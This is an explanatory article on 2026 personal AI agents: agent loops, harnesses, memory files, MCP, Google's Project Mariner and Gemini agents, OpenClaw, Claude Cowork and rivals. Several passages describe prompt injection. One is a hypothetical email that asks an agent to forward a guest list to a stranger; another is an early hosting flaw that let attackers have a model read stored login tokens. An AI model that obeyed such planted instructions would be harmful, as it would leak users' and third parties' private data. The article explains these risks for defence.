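# Google's Remy leak, Gemini Spark and the 2026 competition in personal AI agents

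## What a personal AI agent is and how it works

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks in a person's own accounts and apps, often without waiting for a prompt each time. It might sort email, move a meeting or keep a spreadsheet current. Some people run one themselves with OpenClaw, an open-source program that drew a large following in 2026. Others subscribe to one hosted by a company, such as Gemini Spark, which Google announced in May 2026. Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes Spark as a personal agent that can automate complex workflows and manage schedules for ongoing tasks.

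A chatbot also runs on a language model and can look the same as an agent on a phone, but it only displays the text that the model produces, and the user has to act on it. In an agent, some of the model's text consists of commands, which a surrounding program executes. If a user asks to move a dentist's appointment, a chatbot writes a message for the user to send. An agent with access to the user's mail and calendar can find a free slot, write to the dentist and update the calendar entry.

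The line between them is blurry, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and a search is already an action. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a security paper, defines an agent as a system that plans and executes the actions a complex goal requires "without human intervention at every step". That makes agency a matter of degree: how many steps go by before a person looks. (The paper keeps the phrase "personal AI agents" for programs on a single user's own machine. Common usage is wider and takes in hosted products too.)

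### The loop

Nearly all of these systems work by repeating one short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same cycle works for errands.

The user states a goal. The program around the model puts it in a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of tools with each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model may begin with a plan; Codex has a tool just for writing and revising one. Then the model produces a tool call, a short structured request such as "search mail for messages from Priya since Monday". The model can't run the search itself, so the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which generates the next step.

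This loop continues until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. The message may report finished work or ask a question, and control then returns to the user.

A plan made at the start is partly a guess, so the results matter more than the plan. Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes with approval a guide that says an agent needs "ground truth" from its surroundings at each step to judge its progress. The guide also recommends a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of rounds, because a model may wrongly judge that it has finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a stricter method, in which the user defines "done" and a second model checks that condition whenever the first tries to stop. This suits programming, where a test passes or fails, but few household errands have such a test.

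The loop also makes agents cost more to run than chatbots. In Codex, every call to the model resends the whole conversation so far. If the first prompt holds *p* tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each step adds *k* more, then *n* calls send *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, 20 calls send 290,000 tokens and 40 calls send 980,000. Caching lets the provider reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, and Bolin reports that computation then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. This works only if the beginning matches exactly, and Codex once lost the saving because a bug listed the same tools in a varying order.

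### The parts around the model

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It gives the model tools, memory and a working environment, and it runs the loop. Its design can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. Engineers built resets into the harness to correct this. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer wrapped up early, so the resets were useless.

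The context window is also one reason why agents need memory. When a conversation grows too long, the harness can replace it with a summary, which may omit a detail that matters later. Many agents use a plain file to keep information after a task ends. *MEMORY Wins All* describes how the agent writes facts, preferences and past results into the file, and the harness loads the contents into the prompt of every later session. The model therefore receives everything in the file without having to look it up, including any old mistakes.

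*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent carries forward permissions, saved logins, unfinished commitments and the conditions for waking up, as well as memory, and that any of these can become outdated. For example, a saved login may still open an account long after the user meant the access to end. The survey uses "always-on" for any agent whose behaviour depends on such stored state, whether or not it runs all day. In everyday use, the term has the narrower meaning of an agent that keeps working, or wakes on a schedule or event, while its user's devices are off.

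A connected app is a service, such as email or a shopping site, that the user has allowed the agent to read or act in. Developers once had to build each connection separately. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that its documentation compares to a USB-C port, since one connector works with many devices. A service that supports MCP offers a list of tools. The harness fetches the list, the model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, and the service returns either a result or an error that the model can use to try again. Anthropic released the standard in November 2024. By December 2025, when the company gave it to the Linux Foundation, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted MCP by then, so supporting it does little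 on its own to set one company's agent apart.

Schedules and triggers start the loop without a message from the user. A schedule starts it at a set time, and a trigger starts it when an event occurs, such as a flight delay. The choice affects the bill because the agent calls the model at least once each time the loop starts. An agent that checks an inbox every five minutes makes at least 288 calls a day, while one that checks hourly makes at least 24.

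A confirmation step is a point at which the agent must stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* gives sending an email and completing a purchase as typical cases. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it leaves the design to app developers. MCP also lets a tool pause in the middle of a call to ask for approval, and since the July 2026 release, the connection no longer has to stay open while the user decides. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an executive at the database company Supabase welcomed the change because it lets the company's tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

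Confirmation steps guard against both ordinary mistakes and deliberate manipulation. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or web page, so that the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. This is possible because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same prompt and can mistake one for the other. OpenAI considers it unlikely that the problem will ever be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

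If an agent needs confirmation while its user is asleep, it has to wait until the user wakes up, but letting it work without asking risks damage before anyone can step in. Anthropic's guide to loops suggests a mode that lets scheduled coding work run without asking for permission. Google warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action, and advises against scheduling sensitive tasks at all.

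### On the user's computer or in the cloud

A harness can run on the user's own computer or on a rented machine in a data centre. The rented machine may belong to the company that sells the agent, or the user may rent a cheap server and install an open-source agent on it. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) reports that hobbyists rent servers for this purpose.

An agent that runs on the user's own computer can have very broad access, including local files and a browser already signed in to the user's accounts, but it works only while the computer is awake. A cloud agent keeps working after the user closes the laptop. Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026) describes this as the main attraction. A cloud agent starts with access to the accounts the user has connected and has more trouble with other websites. When Google's agent reaches a sign-in page in its cloud browser,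 it stops until the user takes over.

Users of a hosted agent typically pay for a subscription with usage limits. An open-source agent on a home computer may be free to install, but it usually calls a model in a data centre, and the owner pays for those calls. The owner can avoid that charge only by running the model at home too, which requires powerful enough hardware.

A local agent is less private if its model runs elsewhere, because it sends every email it reads to the model's provider as part of the prompt. If the harness resends the whole conversation at each step, it sends those emails again each time. The emails stay on the user's own hardware only if the model is local too. With a hosted agent, the provider also stores data beyond the prompts. Google, for example, saves the cookies from its cloud browser, including those that keep a user signed in, until the user or Google deletes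 them.

One security advantage of hosting is that a specialist can keep passwords separate from the code the agent runs. In an early version of its service for hosted agents, Anthropic kept login tokens in the same container where the model's code ran, so an attacker could steal them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic later moved the tokens to a vault. A separate program now fetches them when a tool needs them, and Anthropic says the harness never handles them. A home user who gives an agent full access to a laptop would have to build that separation themselves.

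### Through an interface or through the screen

An agent can act on a service in two ways. It can use the service's programming interface, a set of commands meant for other software. For example, it sends "create event, 14 June, 3 pm" to a calendar and gets back either the new entry or an error. MCP tools generally work like this. An agent can also use the screen, as a browser agent does when it looks at a web page, then clicks and types as a person would.

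The interface is usually quicker and easier to check. One command can replace a dozen clicks, each of which would need another round of the loop, and a clear error is easier to interpret than a page that fails to change. A service may also offer an agent only the tools the user has authorized. But not every service has an interface that agents can use. If a restaurant has no interface for bookings, or doesn't want agents to use it, the agent can't book that way.

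Screen control works, in principle, on any site that a person can use. It also exposes the agent to far more text from strangers, because reviews, advertisements and comments appear on the same pages as the buttons it needs. In a signed-in browser session, the agent can do anything its user could do there unless the harness restricts it. Many agents combine the methods, using programming interfaces for mail and calendars and a browser for the rest.

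### One task from start to finish

Suppose a woman is organising a family reunion. She has invited sixty people by email and keeps the guest list in a spreadsheet. She tells her agent to watch her inbox for replies, keep the list up to date and, on 1 June, draft reminders to anyone who hasn't answered. It helps that her instruction is narrow. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to review emails and take "whatever action is needed", because a hidden instruction could be mistaken for part of such a broad request. She connects her mail and the spreadsheet, and the harness saves the task with two triggers, a new reply and the 1 June date.

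A reply arrives and starts the agent. The harness assembles the prompt, and the model's first call searches her mail. How much private data the agent reads depends on the search. A query for the invitation's subject line returns a few messages, while a query for everything new also returns her bank statements. The search also brings in text written by other people. Most of them are cousins, but anyone who has her address can send a message with the right subject line.

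The cousin's message reads, "Count me in, and please add my husband. He's vegetarian." The model calls the spreadsheet tool to find her row, which exposes more private data (sixty names and addresses), then marks her as coming and adds her husband. It doesn't ask the user first because the user requested this kind of edit and can easily undo it, and asking each time would defeat the purpose. A more cautious design might still ask, and Google includes changes to a user's data among the actions that can call for confirmation. If the cousin had instead replied "should be fine unless work gets in the way," recording a yes would be a guess, so the agent should leave the row open and ask her.

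"Please add my husband" is an instruction from someone other than the user, and the agent was right to act on it, so a rule to ignore every instruction in an email would stop the agent from doing its task. A second email with the same subject line might say that the caterer needs the full guest list and give an address to forward it to. That request has the same form as the cousin's, but following it would give sixty people's details to a stranger.

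OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides such an attack into a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that does harm in the wrong context. The agent has to read replies to do the reunion task, so the source can't be removed. But she asked only for drafts, so the agent doesn't need the ability to send mail, which is the sink here. If the mail connection includes that ability anyway, the agent must stop before sending and show her the recipient and the text.

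On 1 June the second trigger fires. The agent reads the guest list, finds fourteen people with no answer, searches the inbox again for late replies and writes fourteen drafts. The guest list now contains text from strangers' emails, such as the note "vegetarian", so an instruction that the agent copied into a cell in May could still influence it in June. The agent reports that the drafts are ready and stops. She reads each draft and checks its address before sending it.

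## Google's agents before Remy: Project Mariner and Gemini Agent, December 2024 to May 2026

Google introduced Project Mariner, a browser agent, in December 2024 as an experimental Chrome extension open only to selected testers. Google staff had known it as Project Jarvis, according to Cuthbertson (2024) in *Google’s latest AI will change the way we use the internet forever*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the prototype "not always accurate and slow to complete tasks" in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024), but predicted rapid improvement. Google closed Mariner in May 2026, after moving much of its technology into other products.

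### How Mariner worked

Mariner ran the usual agent loop, with a screenshot of the page as the model's main input. A Gemini model interpreted the screenshot along with the page's text, code and forms, then chose an action, such as clicking a button or typing a date. The extension carried out the action, and the program took another screenshot to capture the result. Mariner could act only in the browser's active tab, and it asked the user for confirmation before making a purchase.

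He, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe a loop of this kind for their own agent in *WebVoyager*. Before each screenshot goes to the model, a script draws a numbered box around every link, button and text field, so the model can choose "click 12" instead of estimating where the button is. The model *M* chooses the next action from the user's instruction *I* and the observations *o* and actions *a* so far, *a*ₜ = *M*(*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *I*), and the browser returns the next observation. To keep the prompt manageable, the program includes only the last three observations, along with all the actions and the model's notes on why it took them. A run ends when the model gives an answer or reaches 15 steps. In one example, the agent clicked through Apple's website to find the nearest shop where a customer in a given Los Angeles postcode could collect an iPad cover.

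In May 2025 Google moved Mariner's work from the user's browser to virtual machines, which are simulated computers in a data centre. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mariner could then run up to ten tasks at once. Google also opened it to American subscribers of AI Ultra, which cost $249.99 a month. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* describes a live view of each task, with buttons to pause it or take over. If a site required a password or payment details, Mariner might stop and have the user type them. Users could also teach it a task by recording their screen while explaining aloud what they were doing. Mariner turned the recording into a list of steps that the user could edit and run again.

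The slowness of each task mattered less when ten were running in the background. But users couldn't closely watch ten browsers at once, and the same help page told them to supervise Mariner closely on important tasks and on signed-in sites with sensitive data, because its safeguards might not work.

### What the launch score measured

At launch, Google reported that Mariner had scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that He and colleagues published along with their own agent. The score was a record at the time, well above their agent's 59.1%. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. A typical task is to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a games console. Human judges, or a model used in their place, decide from screenshots whether the agent completed the task, and wasted steps don't lower the score.

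The researchers left out every site that required a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that blocks automated visitors. So the score is very weak evidence of how well the agent would handle email, calendars or bank accounts, where a personal agent would do much of its work.

WebVoyager's tasks were also easier than they looked. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, wrote a simple program that searched Google, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. It solved 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, a harder benchmark they built from 300 tasks on 136 sites. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, had the highest score they measured on that benchmark, 61%.

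Scores on both benchmarks have risen since, and Mariner's launch score would be unremarkable today. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 93.4% on an updated WebVoyager and 78.3% on Online-Mind2Web for a model with only 27 billion parameters.

### Why working through the screen is slow and costly

Much of the delay comes from the model. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two open-source agents on 39 desktop tasks and found that model calls for planning and checking took at least three quarters of the time, while taking screenshots and performing clicks took less than 4%. Each prompt included the screenshots from earlier steps, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Even the best of 16 agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than the tasks needed. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person under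 30 seconds.

Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, but the gap hasn't closed. In August 2026, *ComponentBench* (2026) compared agents with people on tasks involving web interface components. The fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as a person, and the slowest 21.5 times.

Agents must also wait for web pages to load and respond. *Skim* (2026) measured three web agents on 151 WebVoyager tasks and found that a typical step took 4.7 seconds for the model and 6.6 seconds for the browser. A task took 30 to 120 seconds and cost $0.20 to $0.50 in model fees. For 55.8% of the tasks, a plain download of the page would have supplied the information without a browser.

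Web pages also change. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks from 2023, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recordings. A routine that a user had taught Mariner could become outdated in the same way. An agent that examines the page each time can often find a button that has moved, but a pop-up or an unusual layout may still cause it to make mistakes.

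Several groups have tested both methods on identical tasks. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) uses four imitation online shops, where agents could search, compare prices and check out through either the web pages or MCP tools. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compare using desktop programs through the screen with using them through typed commands. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) covers three business platforms, one of them made by the researchers' employer, ServiceNow. Its alternative to the screen was an agent that wrote its own code to call each platform's programming interface.

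| Test | Through the page or screen | Through commands or an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Steiner and colleagues: online shopping, average of four models | 57% completed, 291 seconds, $0.52 | 62% completed, 62 seconds, $0.27 |
| Wei and colleagues: desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% completed, 622 seconds | 67.2% completed, 141 seconds |
| Zhou and colleagues: desktop tasks, best agent of each kind | 59.1% completed, 456 seconds | 48.2% completed, 188 seconds |
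| Bechard and colleagues: business software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% completed, $3.29 | 72.7% completed, $0.56 |

Commands and interfaces were faster or cheaper in every test. Screenshots can't fully explain the difference, because the page agent in the shopping test read each page as text, without images. It still had to find the search box, fill it in, submit it and read through the results, whereas the MCP agent sent one request.

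In *Beyond Browsing* (2024), agents that used programming interfaces took fewer steps and succeeded more often than browsing agents, but they cost more because their prompts had to describe many possible commands.

### What browser agents can reach

The success rates in the table are much less one-sided. Screen agents completed more tasks on desktop software, and the two methods tied on business software. Interfaces often lack something the task requires. Zhou and colleagues traced 93.8% of 80 failures by their best command-line agent to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. After the researchers repaired the commands, using their knowledge of what the test would check, the success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. On Chrome tasks, the best screen agent succeeded 88.2% of the time and the best command-line agent 35.3%.

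One of Bechard's examples shows how this happens. An agent with a ready-made set of MCP tools had to order an iPad Pro from a company catalogue. It found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. Agents with these off-the-shelf tools completed only 32.9% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, less than half the rate of either method in the table. (The browser agent failed to order the iPad too, after getting lost in the page's layout. The agent that wrote its own code made several errors, recovered and placed the order.)

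A page made for people also contains guidance that a bare command may lack. For example, a form shows which fields to fill in and supplies default values, while an agent using commands has to know or guess both.

The main advantage of browser agents is that they can use sites that offer no programming interface, and *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) bases its case for screen agents on this. On some large sites, agents may not need to work through the screen for long. Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page shows the agent finding a family recipe in Google Drive and adding the missing ingredients to a cart on Instacart, the grocery delivery site. By May 2026, Google (2026) listed Instacart, Expedia and Booking.com among the companies experimenting with WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent in the browser.

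### Gemini Agent and automatic browsing in Chrome

A year before it closed Mariner, Google was already planning to combine the two methods. In *Google I/O 2025*, his speech at the company's developer conference, chief executive Pichai (2025) described computer use as one part of a broader set of tools. In his example, an agent in the Gemini app would search for a flat by adjusting the filters on Zillow, a property site, then use MCP to access the listings and schedule a tour. He also promised agent features in Chrome and Search, and said outside developers would get Mariner's computer-use abilities through the Gemini API, Google's programming interface for its models.

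In November 2025 Google launched Gemini Agent, later renamed, as a feature of the Gemini app for Ultra subscribers. It could browse websites as Mariner did, but it also had direct connections to Gmail and Google Calendar. In one of Google's demonstrations, Mariner had to open an email inbox as a web page to find a furniture order before it could hire someone to assemble the furniture. An agent with a direct connection can search the mail with a single command and use the browser only for the hiring site.

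Google then added automatic browsing to Chrome in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. This was closer to the original Mariner because the agent clicked and typed in the user's own browser, where the user might already be signed in. Mariner now overlapped with two newer Google products.

### The closure

In March 2026 Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that Google had moved some of the staff who worked on Mariner to higher-priority projects. His sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to MediaPost. A Google spokesperson confirmed the changes and told Wired that Mariner's computer-use capabilities would become part of the company's agent strategy, and that some were already in Gemini Agent. Search Engine Journal's *Why New Google Agent May Be A Pivot Related To OpenClaw Trend* reports that many of the staff moved to Gemini Agent too. The spokesperson's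 statement quoted in the article doesn't support that, because it mentions only the technology moving there.

Google shut Mariner down without warning on Monday, May 4, 2026, according to a PCMag report excerpted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). In a notice on Mariner's page, Google thanked users, told them that "its technology voyaged to other Google products" and suggested Gemini Agent for complex tasks.

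Neither the notice nor the spokesperson's statement gave a reason, but reporters suggested some. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) cited the computing power that screenshots require and the slowness and mistakes of browser agents. It also noted the growing popularity of OpenClaw and Claude Code, which can work directly with files and code. The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI* cited weak demand across the industry. Its main evidence was OpenAI's browser-based ChatGPT Agent, whose weekly paying users fell from an initial four million to below one million within a few months.

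The measurements above make the cost explanation believable, though none of them come from Mariner. Demand is harder to judge, because the ChatGPT Agent figures concern another company's product and Mariner's audience was always going to be small at $249.99 a month. Google's statements fit a more modest explanation, that the company no longer needed a separate prototype once its other products could do the same work. Gemini Spark, which Google announced two weeks later, has a browser in the cloud, so the company had not given up on browsing.

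## OpenClaw, Claude Cowork and the rivals Google faced in early 2026

While Google was moving Mariner's technology into other products, the agent that drew the most attention was OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, a programmer in Austria, started it on his own in November 2025 as a way to reach a language model through WhatsApp, and OpenAI hired him within three months. During the same period, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, which works on the files on a subscriber's computer. When Google's Remy leaked in May 2026, reporters compared it with OpenClaw.

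### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that people install on their own computer or a rented server. Its central program, the Gateway, runs all the time and passes messages between a language model and the chat apps its owner already uses. The project description lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage among the supported apps. The owner can text the agent from a phone, and the agent does the work on the computer or server where it is installed.

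The model can come from almost any company. According to UNU, the United Nations University, owners can connect a cloud model such as Claude or run one on their own hardware, and can switch between models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, asked his own copy to list its tools, which included editing files, searching the web, controlling a browser and running commands. Running commands is the most powerful of these because it lets the agent do nearly anything its owner could do by typing at that computer.

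OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes a single folder of ordinary text files that hold an agent's character, instructions and memory. AGENTS.md contains working rules, SOUL.md sets the persona and tone, and USER.md records the owner's lasting preferences in up to 4,000 characters. OpenClaw loads all three at the start of every session. The agent also writes a searchable daily log and keeps a shorter file, MEMORY.md, for facts and decisions that will stay useful. MEMORY.md should load only in private conversations with the owner, so that its contents stay out of group chats.

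An owner can therefore change how the agent behaves by editing a text file. But the model receives these files only as part of its prompt, so a rule in AGENTS.md can't block an action. According to the documentation, for example, notes about tools in that file don't change which tools the agent can use.

OpenClaw's skills are add-ons, each a folder of written instructions for one kind of task, such as using a particular service. Owners can write their own or download other people's from ClawHub, the project's sharing site. OpenClaw could gain abilities this way much faster than Steinberger could have built them, but owners who download a skill are giving their agent instructions written by a stranger.

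OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* also describes a timer that starts the agent loop every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for owners who sign in with an Anthropic account. Each time, the harness sends the model a standing prompt to read and follow a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md. A sample checklist has the agent scan the inbox for anything urgent and, in the daytime, check in briefly with its owner. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness discards without showing it to the owner.

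Heartbeats can be expensive. According to the documentation, a heartbeat that resends the whole conversation uses about 100,000 tokens. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens, most of them used on checks that find nothing new. Starting each heartbeat in a fresh session reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, or at most 240,000 a day, but the model then can't see the recent conversation. In the version from early May 2026, heartbeats sent no messages until the owner chose a chat app to receive them, so a new installation was less proactive than OpenClaw's reputation suggested.

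### Why it spread, and how far

The project changed its name four times in its first ten weeks. Willison traced the names through its code history, which begins on November 24, 2025 with Warelay, a "WhatsApp Relay". It became Clawdis in December, Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw on January 30. In the announcement of the final name, Steinberger said he had first called the agent Clawd, a pun on Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. He also said the project had drawn two million visitors in a single week.

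The best-documented measure of OpenClaw's popularity is its number of stars on GitHub, which hosts its code. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded 117,532 stars on January 30. By February 15 Willison counted 196,000, along with 10,000 code changes from 600 contributors. The total reached 247,000 on March 2, and an online guide, *OpenClaw*, gives 373,000 as of May. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history.

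OpenClaw's GitHub stars show that an enormous number of programmers noticed it, but they are poor evidence of how many were still running it a month later. Starring a project takes one click, and people rarely remove the star when they lose interest. The project's foundation later reported 4.5 million "new claws" a week. That figure probably counts downloads rather than users, and one owner can download the program many times.

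Hardware sales offer some evidence of demand, since many users bought a small computer to leave running. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, bought a Mac mini for this, and a shop assistant told him they were "selling like hotcakes". Shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes very cheap small computers, rose as much as 42% in two days in February. The Telegraph attributed the rise to OpenClaw. Reuters also pointed to the chief executive's purchase of company stock, and two London traders told Reuters that the cause was unclear.

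One of several explanations for the enthusiasm is that the models had improved. People were posting stories of agents that checked them in for flights or fought an insurance claim to the end. Leonis Newsletter's *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect*, written by investors, argues that such long tasks became possible only when models, above all Claude Opus 4.5, could recover from their own mistakes. The timing fits, because Anthropic released that model on the day of OpenClaw's first code change. But the same model was available in Anthropic's own products, which didn't set off a similar craze.

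OpenClaw gave people a different way to use the model. In February, Willison singled out the ability to control a home computer from a phone and to run tasks on a schedule. Steinberger was taken with moments when the agent did something he hadn't programmed. According to Fortune (2026), it worked out how to transcribe voice messages and once checked on him after surgery.

OpenClaw's appeal was also partly political. *The Lobster*, a column by the technology investor and writer M.G. Siegler, draws on a Verge report from ClawCon, a gathering of several hundred fans in Manhattan. Many of them saw the project as a way out of an industry that a handful of companies control. At the end of January, an entrepreneur opened Moltbook, a social network for agents, and its posts about machine consciousness brought OpenClaw into the general press. Willison told The New York Times that most of it was "complete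 slop", but he also saw it as a sign of real demand for this kind of assistant.

OpenClaw soon had imitators. Karpathy was wary of running OpenClaw and found NanoClaw more appealing because its core is about 4,000 lines of code, few enough to read through. By late February, Willison thought "claw" was becoming the general word for agents that run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps and can schedule their own tasks. In China, Tencent and Z.ai offered services based on OpenClaw, while the government restricted its use in state agencies and banks because of security concerns.

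### Steinberger joins OpenAI

Steinberger announced on February 15, 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. Fortune reported that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on server costs and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had approached him personally. He chose OpenAI for access to its "latest toys". *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a blog post in which he said his goal was to build "an agent that even my mum can use". He thought this would take the newest models and more work on safety.

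OpenAI hired OpenClaw's developer but didn't buy the software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The hire still mattered for the reputations of OpenAI and Anthropic. By Gizmodo's (2026) account, people had come to think of ChatGPT as an app for chatting and of Claude as the tool for serious work, and the OpenClaw craze had brought Anthropic even more attention.

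The OpenClaw Foundation took some months to become a working organisation. In March Dave Morin, who was helping to set it up, discussed its plans in This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future (w/Dave Morin)* (2026). The hosts reassured listeners that Steinberger would keep control of the project's direction. The foundation, an American non-profit that hopes to be neutral ground for every AI lab, announced its first full-time staff in the summer.

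Its neutrality has limits. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions while working for OpenAI, where he also leads Claw Labs, a team working on improvements that both organisations share. OpenAI is also one of the foundation's major donors, though the University of Michigan gives more. The licence is probably the stronger safeguard, because it lets anyone copy the code and continue developing it without Steinberger or OpenAI.

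Other companies were already using that freedom. Nvidia released NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's open models and a more secure environment for running it.

### Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026, two weeks before Clawdbot became Moltbot. Cowork grew out of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which programmers use mainly by typing in a command window. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), developers had quickly begun to use Claude Code for almost everything besides coding. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, also considered Claude Code a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", since running code and commands covers almost any task on a computer. He thought it needed a friendlier interface.

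Claude Cowork runs in Anthropic's desktop app. The user picks a folder, and Claude can then read, edit and create files in it. Anthropic's examples include sorting and renaming the files in a downloads folder, and turning receipt screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude makes a plan, works through it and reports on its progress, and the user can queue more tasks in the meantime. It can also use apps the user has already connected to Claude, and work on websites if the user adds Claude's Chrome extension.

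Cowork runs on the same underlying agent as Claude Code, which Anthropic presented as a guarantee of quality. Workers had been complaining about "workslop", AI output so full of mistakes that fixing it takes longer than doing the job. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports the company's response that software engineers rely on Claude Code and wouldn't trust it if its work needed constant repair. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to Cowork, because engineers can run tests on code, but someone who gets a new expenses spreadsheet from Cowork has to check it against the receipts.

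Cowork and OpenClaw differ most in how much access they start with. In Cowork, Claude can't see a folder or connected app until the user grants access, and it asks before taking significant actions, though Anthropic warns that it can delete files if it misreads an instruction. OpenClaw can run commands across the owner's machine, and the sandbox that would confine them is off by default. Cowork also works only with Claude, and at launch the user had to be at the computer to give it a task.

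At first, only Mac users who subscribed to Anthropic's Max plans, at $100 or $200 a month, could use Claude Cowork, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic added the $20 Pro plan on January 16, team and enterprise plans a week later, and Windows on February 10. The company still called Cowork a research preview.

Anthropic then added several of the features that had made OpenClaw popular. In late February it let people control a Claude Code session from a phone. Willison found it "a little bit janky" and had to approve every new action. The next day Anthropic gave Cowork scheduled tasks, but they ran only while the computer was awake and the app open. Tasks missed while the computer was asleep ran when it woke. OpenClaw agents also stop when a laptop sleeps, which is why so many people bought a Mac mini. On March 17 Anthropic released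 Dispatch, which sends tasks to Claude from a phone, according to Claw Times, a site devoted to OpenClaw news. That month Drew judged that Anthropic was closing the gap, in an article in The Information titled *Claude is Gaining on OpenClaw*.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Nous Research

OpenAI had been selling agents for longer. In January 2025 it released Operator, a browser agent, to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. In July 2025 it combined Operator's browsing with a command line and connected apps in ChatGPT agent, which was also available to $20-a-month subscribers. ChatGPT agent runs on a virtual computer in OpenAI's cloud, and users could set a finished task to repeat, so it could do some scheduled work with their devices off months before OpenClaw existed. It nevertheless lost more than three quarters of its weekly paying users, the decline that The Decoder cited when Mariner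 closed.

So running in the cloud and offering scheduled tasks weren't enough to keep users. ChatGPT agent had to do much of its work through web pages, with the delays and mistakes common to browser agents, and users had to think of a task and set it up. OpenClaw messaged its owner in a chat app and could start a conversation itself. That may explain why the two products were received differently, though their audiences were also very different, as OpenClaw's early users enjoyed setting it up.

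In April 2026 OpenAI added workspace agents to ChatGPT. They automate office tasks, and companies can customise them for particular roles. These were tools for employers, and Steinberger's team had not yet released a personal agent.

Microsoft's agents were also mostly for workplaces. The company sold its Copilot assistant to businesses that used Word, Outlook and Teams, and offered them Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents that could, for example, answer staff questions from company documents. It changed its position on personal agents within a few months. In February 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus because of the security risk. By early May, Microsoft employees were testing ClawPilot, a desktop program based on OpenClaw, under the name Project Lobster. Microsoft later announced Scout, a line of always-on agents for companies, which also uses OpenClaw's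 code.

Nous Research, an AI lab known for its open models, competed more directly with OpenClaw through Hermes Agent, another open-source agent that people can run themselves and reach through chat apps. Its design is very similar to OpenClaw's, and it also has a SOUL.md file for personality and a MEMORY.md file for facts, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*. By August it also had heartbeats, at intervals as short as 60 seconds, according to the lab's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

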